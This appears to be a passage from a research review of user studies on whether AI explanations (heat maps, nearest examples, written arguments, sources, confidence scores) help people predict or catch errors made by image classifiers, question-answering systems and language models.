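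The researchers then added a quality score that combined two checks made by other models: what share of the visual details in the explanation were in the image, and whether the explanation favoured the given answer over the alternatives. Compared with showing the explanation alone, adding this score raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. The score worked about as well when the researchers labelled it as the AI's confidence, so people seem to have benefited from the number whatever they thought it measured. As with the error maps, the help came from a separate estimate of whether the model was right.

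Written explanations on their own may make wrong answers more believable. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 AI models that graded answers to questions about images. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a plausible one. With explanations, they also rejected fewer correct answers, so they became more lenient without clearly changing how well they told right from wrong. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient towards wrong answers. People might react differently, especially if they can easily check the image.

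*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from a model designed to be checked. The model, trained to answer questions about scanned documents, first marks the relevant parts of the page, then draws a box around the predicted location of the answer, and finally reads the answer only from inside that box. In a study with 17 people, participants could reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

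Unlike the attention maps in Ray's study, these boxes look different when the model is wrong. On average they covered 70% of the true answer's location when the model was right and 13% when it was wrong. The design lowers performance, though. On one standard test the model scored 0.43, compared with 0.77 for a similar model without the restriction. A box around the answer also nearly reveals it, so participants were checking a prediction rather than foreseeing a failure.

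None of these three studies repeats the Vicki test, in which people must predict a failure before they know the answer. But the failures of newer models seem predictable in principle. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a small model could learn to predict, from the image and question alone, when leading vision-language models would fail and how. When two of these models got the same question wrong, they failed for the same kind of reason 71–76% of the time. A person who learned one model's common weak spots might therefore find it easier to predict the next model's failures.

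## Do explanations reveal the errors of image and text classifiers?

Many classifiers have far fewer possible answers than Vicki's thousand, so people should find them easier to predict. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers tested explanations on classifiers of photographs, film reviews and tables of personal data. Some explanations clearly helped people predict a classifier's output, but there is much less evidence that they helped people foresee its errors or notice them afterwards.

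### Predicting the output

Hase and Bansal ran their simulation tests with 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. One classifier labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

They compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation. Anchor looks for a rule, such as the presence of certain words, under which the model's output almost always stays the same. The decision-boundary method edits the input one step at a time until the output flips. The prototype method shows the most similar past case. The composite method combines LIME with the other three.

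| Explanation | Film reviews: change in accuracy (points) | Income: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Before seeing explanations, people correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs on reviews and 71% on incomes. Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant (p = 0.014). When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the prototype method raised accuracy at counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons, and the study found two. But the margins of error were around nine points or more, so the study could easily have missed real gains.

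LIME may have done better on incomes because every record has the same columns. A student who learns that one column matters can use this on the next record, while a word that mattered in one review may never come up again. In a related failure, the classifier had labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the sentence contained "bittersweet". The edited sentence replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and could not help students predict the new label. The label changed to negative, which only 7 of 13 answers predicted.

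*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested six kinds of heat map on 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers to seven new ones. Heat maps appeared only on the five photographs they studied. Some participants saw no maps, and others saw maps from a program that did not use the classifier. Each group had about 30 people.

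| Scenario | No map | Irrelevant map | Six kinds of genuine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 66–82% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75% | 77% | 80–85% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 56% | 54–60% |

(The percentages are averages over the three rounds.)

The husky scenario repeats the experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues, but measures how well people predict the classifier's output instead of how much they trust it. The classifier again relied on the background, and it misclassified half the examples. Of the heat maps, Grad-CAM's helped most, raising people's accuracy by about 21 points, although Chandrasekaran and colleagues had tried the same method on Vicki without success. A person who sees a husky and predicts "wolf" has also predicted an error, so this is good evidence that heat maps can help people foresee errors. However, the flaw was unusually easy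 to see because the researchers had built it in on purpose.

On the leaves, the best maps raised accuracy by about ten points. Part of the benefit was that people learned faster. People with the simplest maps led people without maps by 13 points in the first round, but by less than four in the third. These participants were not botanists and probably couldn't tell the two families apart, so they were learning to copy the classifier without learning where it was wrong.

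### The two foxes

Colin and colleagues designed their third scenario to test whether heat maps help people understand a classifier's failures. They chose kit foxes and red foxes because the classifier often confused the two, so the researchers could show equal numbers of right and wrong answers. None of the six kinds of heat map helped people more than having no map.

This experiment tested simulation rather than failure prediction. Participants predicted whether the classifier would answer "kit fox" or "red fox", but they were not asked whether that answer would be wrong, and they never saw the true species. As with the hip-fracture model, someone could predict every answer without knowing which ones were errors.

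There may also have been little to learn. People without maps correctly predicted 58.8% of the classifier's answers in both the first and last rounds, so seeing 15 examples with its answers did not measurably improve their predictions. With about 630 predictions per group, the experiment could have missed a gain of around five points, although the best of the six averages was only 0.1 points above that of the group without maps. The scenario covers only one pair of animals.

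Colin and colleagues attribute the failure to heat maps showing where a classifier finds its evidence but not what it finds there. A viewer can infer the rule if a map highlights snow in one photograph and grass in another, but if it highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions looked across the two categories in each scenario. The more alike the regions looked, the less useful the maps were. Maps that scored better on a standard automatic test of faithfulness to the classifier were no more useful to people, and if anything less so. The explanation is plausible but not established, because all the data come from three scenarios that differ in many other ways.

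### Belief projection

People who have learned nothing about an image classifier tend to assume that it will classify an image as they would. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) calls this habit belief projection. Someone who sees a photograph of a barn expects the classifier to answer "barn". If she always recognises the object and always expects the classifier to agree with her, she will predict all of its correct answers and none of its errors.

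An earlier experiment suggested the same. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a classifier would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones with the classifier's results, and half of the participants also saw heat maps of those 12. Because people can see for themselves whether a photograph has a cat in it, predicting the classifier's result amounts to predicting whether it will fail.

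People with heat maps predicted whether the classifier would be right with 60.7% accuracy, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). Both scores are close to the 57% that someone would have got by predicting failure every time. Participants expected the classifier to be right on 67.3% of the photographs, but it was right on only 42.9%. They predicted 79.4% of its successes, 46.9% of the cases where it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% of the cases where it missed one.

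The paper's conclusion gives slightly different figures for the errors, 49.2% and 43.8%. These are consistent with the earlier ones if they cover only the people who saw heat maps. If so, the maps modestly raised the share of errors that people predicted, from about 37% to just over 46%, and hardly affected their predictions of successes. However, this estimate is reconstructed from averages and is based on only eight errors, and the researchers warn that their design can't support conclusions about separate kinds of outcome.

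The maps also changed what people looked for. Among people who saw maps, 84% of the features they thought the classifier was using were things a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% among people without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. A map can't highlight overall brightness or contrast, so people who rely on it may overlook errors caused by either.

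Yang and colleagues tried to counter belief projection directly. Their method, Bayesian Teaching, treats an explanation as a lesson and chooses its examples by simulating a learner. Suppose the classifier has given answer y to photograph d. The method picks a set of examples E with probability

P(E | y, d) ∝ f(y | d, E),

where f is the probability that the simulated learner would also answer y after studying E. In other words, it favours examples that lead the learner to the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong. The simulated learner was a modified image classifier, and each set had four photographs, two from each of two categories. The same principle applied to pixels instead of whole photographs produces a heat map.

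In one trial, the classifier labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". A participant with the full explanation saw two barns, two flagpoles and a heat map that put more weight on the weathervane than on the building. She then had to choose whether the classifier had answered "barn" or "flagpole". Each participant judged about 150 photographs without feedback, and the classifier was wrong on two-thirds of them.

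| | No explanation (76 people) | Chosen examples and heat maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions when the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct predictions when the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Correct predictions overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

With explanations, people predicted many more of the errors, though still fewer than half, and they also predicted errors more often when there were none. These averages give a d′, a measure of how well people told errors from correct answers, of 0.59 without explanations and 0.65 with them. People became much readier to expect errors but only slightly better at telling where they were. The overall gain also depends on how often the classifier was wrong. With the same rates and a classifier that is right 80% of the time, people would correctly predict about 75% of its answers without explanations and 72% with them.

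Yang and colleagues used 15 conditions, with 631 participants in all, to separate the effects of examples and heat maps. The heat maps helped people predict errors but also led to more false alarms. Well-chosen examples helped only when the classifier was right, mostly with unfamiliar categories, probably because they taught people what the categories look like.

The study still gives good evidence that belief projection happens and that explanations can weaken it. When people were familiar with the categories, they predicted the classifier's successes better and its errors worse, as they would if they were projecting their own beliefs onto it. Heat maps reduced both effects but left people without a good replacement for projection.

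Yang and colleagues used the classifier's answers to make explanations for the same photographs people were judging. Some of the gain could therefore come from the explanations revealing those answers, which Colin and colleagues avoided by leaving explanations out of the test. People also couldn't get such an explanation until the classifier had answered.

### Recognising a wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, told people that a classifier had mislabelled a photograph and asked them to guess which wrong label it had given. They showed the correct label and five options, four of them random. Some workers also saw five heat maps of the same photograph, made by three methods. In the first experiment, people guessed correctly 81% of the time without heat maps and 73% with them. Many workers took part in both conditions,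 and the two conditions used different photographs, so Shen and Huang ran a stricter experiment with separate workers for each condition and the same 200 photographs. Accuracy was again lower with heat maps, at 63% compared with 73% without them.

The researchers also sorted the errors by apparent cause. When the classifier had confused two things that look alike, accuracy in the second experiment fell from 84% to 66%. When it had relied on the surroundings, as when it labelled a bathroom with no curtain "shower curtain", accuracy fell from 59% to 41%. For errors that seemed to come from part of an object or from a second object in the picture, accuracy rose slightly, but not significantly.

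When the alternative labels are random, people can often find the wrong label the classifier chose by picking the one that most resembles the photograph. The heat maps may have distracted participants from this strategy, and showing five at once probably added to the distraction. This display made it harder to guess what an error was, but the study didn't test whether heat maps help people notice an error, because everyone knew that the classifier was wrong.

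Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They showed 320 people photographs, each with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories of mostly everyday things, and others showed 120 breeds of dog. The study used both ordinary photographs and adversarial ones, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the classifier fail. The classifier's label was wrong for two-thirds of the photographs.

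| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and a map of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The nearest examples were the training photographs with the predicted label that the classifier treated as most similar to the photograph in question. They worked best on everyday things. In one case, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The three lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see the mistake, while a heat map only highlighted the bird. Everyone in the study saw three random examples of the predicted category before each question, so the benefit seems to come from the examples'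 similarity to the photograph, not just from seeing examples of the category.

With dog breeds, people shown nearest examples or Extremal Perturbation maps were significantly less accurate than people shown only the classifier's confidence. The maps mark the pixels that best preserve the classifier's score. The harm was clearest on the adversarial photographs, where the nearest examples often showed a breed almost identical to the real one, and people who didn't know dogs took the resemblance as confirmation that the classifier was right. On ordinary dog photographs, however, people did best with nearest examples, the only display with which they slightly outperformed the classifier alone.

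Another reason all the scores on dogs are low is that participants didn't know the researchers had included so many errors. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw nearest examples got 76.7% right, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heat maps got 68.0%. The groups are tiny, but expertise doesn't seem to have made heat maps more useful.

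*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared heat maps with explanations from classifiers that rely on prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs. One of these classifiers, ProtoPNet, labels a bird by matching parts of the photograph to prototypes. Another, ProtoTree, does this in a series of yes-or-no steps. BagNet instead adds up evidence from small regions of the photograph and displays it as a heat map. Participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation. The researchers hid the species names, so participants had to judge the prediction from the explanation.

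| Explanation | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% |

People believed most predictions, whether correct or wrong. By these averages, ProtoPNet and BagNet gave some useful warning of errors, with a d′ of about 0.5, while Grad-CAM and ProtoTree gave almost none. Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias caused by the explanations. They had no group without explanations because, with the names hidden, that group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The study therefore can't show whether explanations made people more trusting or whether people tend to say yes anyway.

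In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible labels and picked the correct one. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71% of the time when the classifier was right and 26% when it was wrong, about what random guessing would give. When the researchers asked which label the classifier had chosen, people still found it 54% of the time in the cases where it was wrong. The maps contained some information about what the classifier preferred, but people couldn't use it to tell whether the preference was correct. (A later section takes up the theory of why these two abilities come apart.)

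Each test had only 50 people. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also argues that HIVE presented prototypes in a way that doesn't match how the classifiers use them, for example by leaving out the scores for how strongly each one matched. Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because people in pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. People's ratings of how alike the patches looked also barely correlated with ProtoTree's scores (0.06). Showing more of the scores would make the displays more complete, but perhaps not more convincing or useful.

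### Similar images before the answer

*Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) is the study closest to the Vicki test. In it, 149 people predicted whether a classifier would label a photograph as related to baseball, and saw its answer after each prediction. Participants recognised baseball pictures about 98% of the time on their own, so predicting the label was nearly the same as predicting whether the classifier would be right. After the first 20 photographs, half the people also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, the images that the classifier represented most similarly.

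People had to predict each of the classifier's answers before it appeared. In the last block of 20, people with the neighbours predicted 14.3 answers correctly and people without them 12.8 (p < 0.0001). But the classifier was right on 14 of every 20 photographs, so someone who assumed it was always right would have scored 14. The researchers had also chosen many photographs whose neighbours belonged to the other category, which probably made the neighbours more revealing than usual.

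Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball themselves, with accuracy falling from 98.9% to around 93%. They seem to have started to see the pictures a little more as the classifier did, which is belief projection in reverse. People who used such a display to make decisions could lose some of the independent judgement they need to correct the model.

### Do people use what the map shows?

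In the age-guessing experiment by Chu and colleagues, random heat maps did about as well as genuine ones, which suggests that people sometimes pay little attention to an explanation's content. Some participants did notice that something was wrong with the maps, and one described them as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought that the model had done a poor job of finding faces but went along with its ages because they sounded mostly right. The researchers also tried introducing the model as a fallible teammate called Pat, without any heat maps, and this worked as well as showing genuine maps.

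The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference, so it probably didn't miss a large effect. However, age guesses have no clear line between right and wrong, and people can move part of the way towards the model's guess. So the result is better evidence about how people treat bad explanations than about whether they can spot a wrong classification.

Nguyen and colleagues had a similar control. Their map of the main object came from a program that used no information about the classifier, yet people did as well with it as with Grad-CAM. But in Colin's husky scenario, people did much better with genuine maps than with irrelevant ones, and Baer and colleagues found in 2026 that less accurate highlighting made people worse at predicting an AI's answers. In both of those studies, people had to predict the output and the highlighted parts revealed a simple rule, so it was worth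 studying the map closely.

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked people with machine learning experience to choose between two models, as engineers often must. Both models were supposed to detect trains and buses, but one had been trained on mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples and then judged which model was more likely to be right about each new image. They averaged 67.8% without explanations. With heat maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, they scored 80.0% when the maps appeared only on the examples and 48.9% when the maps also appeared during the test. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

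Im and colleagues also made artificial "oracle" maps whose highlighting followed simple rules and pointed to the right choice. Even when people had these maps during the test, they scored only 75.6%, again not a significant improvement. The maps did help people describe the models. About 42% of those with oracle maps mentioned that one model responded to cars, compared with 17% of those without explanations.

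In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. Among those who saw no explanations, 83% noticed that the answer never changed for images in which the model had found no train or bus, compared with 12.5% of those who saw ordinary heat maps. Those with heat maps may have been too busy interpreting each one to see the pattern across images. Judging by the percentages, each group probably had about six people, so the study could have missed substantial benefits, and the differences in what people noticed need to be tested again with more participants.

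### Which explanations helped with which task

| Task | Some benefit | No clear benefit, or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | LIME on income data; heat maps on huskies and leaves | all five methods on film reviews; heat maps on foxes; heat maps for guessing a wrong label |
| Predicting errors | heat maps on huskies; nearest neighbours with feedback on baseball pictures | Yang's chosen examples; heat maps in Yang's study, which mostly made people expect more errors |
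| Judging a label already shown | nearest examples on everyday things | heat maps; nearest examples on altered photographs of dogs |
| Choosing the better model | none | heat maps, including the oracle maps |

Heat maps worked best when the model relied on an obviously irrelevant cue, such as snow. Examples worked best when people could see a relevant difference between them and the photograph. In both cases, people already knew enough about the subject to recognise that something was wrong. Most people know that snow doesn't make a dog a wolf, but few know which detail of a dog's coat rules out a particular breed. This fits the proof by Chen and colleagues that people need some prior intuition about the task. These explanations therefore helped least with unfamiliar subjects, where people would most need a model's advice.

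## Do explanations help people spot wrong answers to written questions?

People who ask a system a factual question usually don't know the answer, so they resemble the participants who judged dog breeds and got little from explanations. But an explanation of a written answer can supply facts that a heat map can't. Suppose someone asks how many seasons the television series *Marco Polo* had, and the system answers "two". She can't tell whether that is right. If the system adds a sentence from Wikipedia saying that Netflix cancelled the series after two seasons, she can check the answer against it.

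This is error detection rather than failure prediction, so her success says little about whether she could foresee the system's next mistake. It depends heavily on what she can read. With the source text in front of her, she can in principle settle the matter herself. With only the system's own argument, she has to judge whether the argument sounds right. (A later section discusses checkability as a general account of when explanations help.)

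### A quiz with a computer teammate

*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) tested explanations in Quizbowl, a quiz in which each question appears word by word, with the hardest clues first. Players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. They gain ten points for a right answer and lose five for a wrong one. Each player worked with a search program that looked for the Wikipedia page or old quiz question most relevant to the clues so far and guessed the answer from it.

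The researchers switched three displays on and off: the program's top ten guesses with their scores, highlights on the words in the question that mattered most to the top guess, and snippets from the documents behind that guess. They analysed 1,983 answers from 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts, who competed against each other, and 600 from 30 online workers, who played without opponents.

The highlights and snippets made both enthusiasts and novices more accurate. Highlights helped the enthusiasts most, and snippets helped the novices most. But the novices also became less cautious. They interrupted much later than the enthusiasts without any display but at about the same point with the displays, although they were still less accurate. They answered earlier whether the program's guess was right or wrong. The enthusiasts gave more correct answers earlier without becoming significantly more aggressive,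 apparently because they knew enough to ignore bad suggestions.

Experts sometimes ignored good suggestions too. For a question about Copernicus, the program guessed correctly and showed a relevant snippet, according to which the preface to his book "was not actually by him". Three experts rejected the guess, possibly because the "not" confused them.

The panel of snippets also showed the program's guess, which players without any display didn't see. Some of the benefit of the snippets may therefore have come from seeing the guess.

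### Accepting or rejecting an answer from a search

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) separated the answer from the explanation. Their system answered questions from real Google searches by finding a Wikipedia passage and picking a short answer out of it. It was wrong on half of the questions. Each of 525 online workers accepted or rejected 40 answers, earning 15 cents for accepting a right answer and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

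Some workers heard only the answer, and 57.2% of their decisions were correct. Others also heard the system's confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to better match how often the system was right. The remaining groups got the answer, the confidence and some evidence, either by voice or on a screen.

| What people got besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
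|---|---|---|---|
| Voice: confidence | about 76% | 40% | 68.1% |
| Voice: confidence and one sentence of evidence | about 85% | 34% | 75.6% |
| Screen: confidence and one sentence of evidence | about 81% | 32% | 74.7% |
| Screen: confidence and the whole passage | about 85% | 30% | 77.6% |

(The first column of figures is calculated from the other two, since half the answers were right.)

Evidence helped people accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. This result is much better than most results for images. González and colleagues suggest that the evidence worked because it gave people new information. Readers of a film review, by contrast, can already see the words that an explanation highlights.

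The same passage was less useful when people listened to it. A listener can't easily skip ahead or go back to the phrase that matters. Workers who heard the whole passage made the right decision 70.4% of the time, not significantly more often than with confidence alone, and nearly 65% of them found the responses too long. Short summaries written by the researchers did about as well, at 71.3%.

The gains may be somewhat inflated. No group saw confidence alone on a screen, so the on-screen results combine the effect of the evidence with the effect of reading instead of listening. The researchers also removed questions on which the system had found the right answer in an irrelevant passage, which made an irrelevant passage a more reliable sign of a wrong answer than it would be in ordinary use.

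Even with these advantages, people with evidence accepted about a third of the wrong answers. In 60–65% of these mistakes, the passage was plausible but didn't answer the question. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence about his birth and religious order. Another 30–35% of the mistakes came from words shared by the question and the passage. When asked how many baseball teams are in the National League, the system answered "30" and quoted a sentence that began "A total of 30 teams play in the National League". Many people missed that the sentence went on to mention a second league, with 15 teams in each.

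### Helpful-looking explanations

A single sentence is enough to check the answer in the *Marco Polo* case. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) tested whether explanations help when people can already read the source. Each of 136 participants judged eight answers, four of them wrong, with a passage of around 150 words in view. Some saw highlights on the passage, made by other people or by one of two feature attribution methods. Others saw explanations in words, written by people or by ChatGPT. Control groups saw the answer highlighted, a sentence taken from the passage, or no explanation. The researchers told participants that all the explanations came from an AI.

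Across all groups, participants recognised 95% of the right answers but caught only 52% of the wrong ones. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect their overall accuracy.

| What people saw besides the passage and the answer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| First set of questions: no explanation | 79% |
| Highlights from integrated gradients, an attribution method | 81% |
| Highlights from conservative LRP, another attribution method | 73% |
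| Highlights made by people | 72% |
| Second set of questions: no explanation | 73% |
| Explanations written by people | 77% |
| Explanations written by ChatGPT | 68% |

Participants rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those from integrated gradients, but they judged fewer answers correctly with the human ones. Pafla and colleagues speculate that the highlights rated less helpful made people read more carefully, and people did spend longer on those questions. However, most groups had only 15 people, so the nine-point gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

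People who trusted the AI more also did worse (a correlation of −0.38), as did people who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). The design of the test makes this likely. Almost everyone accepted the right answers, so scores depended mostly on how many wrong answers people rejected, and someone who trusted the AI would reject fewer. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same trust might have gone with better scores. The correlations add to the earlier evidence against relying on people's ratings, but they don't show that liking an explanation causes mistakes.

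### One-sided and two-sided explanations

Language models write fluent arguments for their answers, whether right or wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared such arguments with the texts behind them. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half were true. The model was GPT-3.5, far weaker than current models. For each claim, it read ten passages from Wikipedia and gave a verdict, and 78% of its verdicts were right.

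A one-sided explanation gave an argument for the model's verdict. A two-sided explanation gave one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, without revealing the model's verdict. Other groups read the ten passages themselves, read both the passages and the one-sided explanation, or got no help.

| What people saw besides the claim | Correct when the model's verdict was right | Correct when the model's verdict was wrong |
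|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

One-sided explanations helped people more than any other aid when the model's verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people who read them did worse than people with any other aid or none. Overall, people who read the explanations were about as accurate as people who read the passages (74% and 73%) and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But they would have scored 78% by accepting every verdict, so judging the explanations did not improve their accuracy.

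Two-sided explanations greatly reduced overreliance, but they also led people to reject many of the model's right verdicts. The model was right on 78% of claims, and the rates in the table imply that people with two-sided explanations were right on about 69%. If each disagreement with the model counts as flagging an error, d′, which measures how well people told wrong verdicts from right ones, was about 0.76 with two-sided explanations and 0.74 with one-sided ones. People had become more willing to disagree with the model without getting noticeably better at knowing when they should.

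One reason is that a language model can argue well for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre is third on the all-time list for wins. The model repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim, and correctly put him fifth when arguing against it. A reader with no other source can't tell which number is invented. In other cases the model argued for the same verdict on both sides, which gave away the answer. When people saw two-sided explanations, about 27% of the reasons they gave for their decisions relied on such agreement.

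The retrieved passages did not solve the problem either, because they contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. When some evidence was missing, the model made more mistakes, and people who read the passages were also less accurate. People may therefore lack a good source when the model is more likely to be wrong.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. The participants had finished high school and could follow an argument, but they mostly couldn't solve the problems, which came from a very hard entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

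| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | about 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the model's working | 65% | about 52% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | about 58% | 58.3% |
| The model's full working | 76% | about 55% | 60.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | about 47% | 60.4% |

(The rates for wrong answers are calculated from the other columns.)

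One-sided explanations and the full working mainly led people to accept more right answers, but also slightly more wrong ones. Only two-sided explanations clearly lowered the acceptance of wrong answers in this sample. Palod and colleagues conclude that only these improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this very well. Overall accuracy was the same with the full working as with two-sided explanations, and d′, a measure of the ability to tell right from wrong answers, was about 0.58 with the working and 0.54 with two-sided explanations. With around 200 judgements per group, differences of less than ten points could also be chance.

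In both studies, two-sided explanations mainly made people more cautious. This helps when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a medical dose. The case for two-sided explanations is weak when both mistakes are equally harmful.

### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

A model often has some information about whether its answer is right that its explanation doesn't convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information is lost. They took a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, or to its own answer being true. They showed people the answer with the model's ordinary explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

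They compare right and wrong answers using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Model and task | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
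| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People were only slightly better than chance at judging the answers, and on the multiple-choice questions they were also much too confident in the models. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

In a further experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". The shortest gave only the phrase and the answer, in about nine words. The longest were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, apparently because they took length as a sign of quality. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a negligible difference.

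Expressions of doubt strongly affected people's confidence, so it might help if the model said it was unsure whenever its own confidence was low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of this change by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, people's ratings more closely matched whether the answers were correct, and their AUC rose for all three models. This still needs a direct test, because no group used a model whose wording always matched its confidence.

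The matched wording didn't improve people's final answers on the multiple-choice questions, because people who doubted an answer usually didn't know the right one. When people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links to sources, which many chatbots now provide. They had 308 people answer eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. The researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had ChatGPT write explanations for both the right and the wrong answer to each question, and took the links from an AI search engine.

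| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the wrong answers fitted their expectations. Explanations made them accept more of both. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when they had sources. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

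The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any. That gap may partly reflect that careful people click more and might have done better anyway. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer more believable, especially to people who never open them.

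Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, though, and with only three such questions, some other feature of them may have made people suspicious. People also accepted about 73% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, so a contradiction may do little more than cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation.

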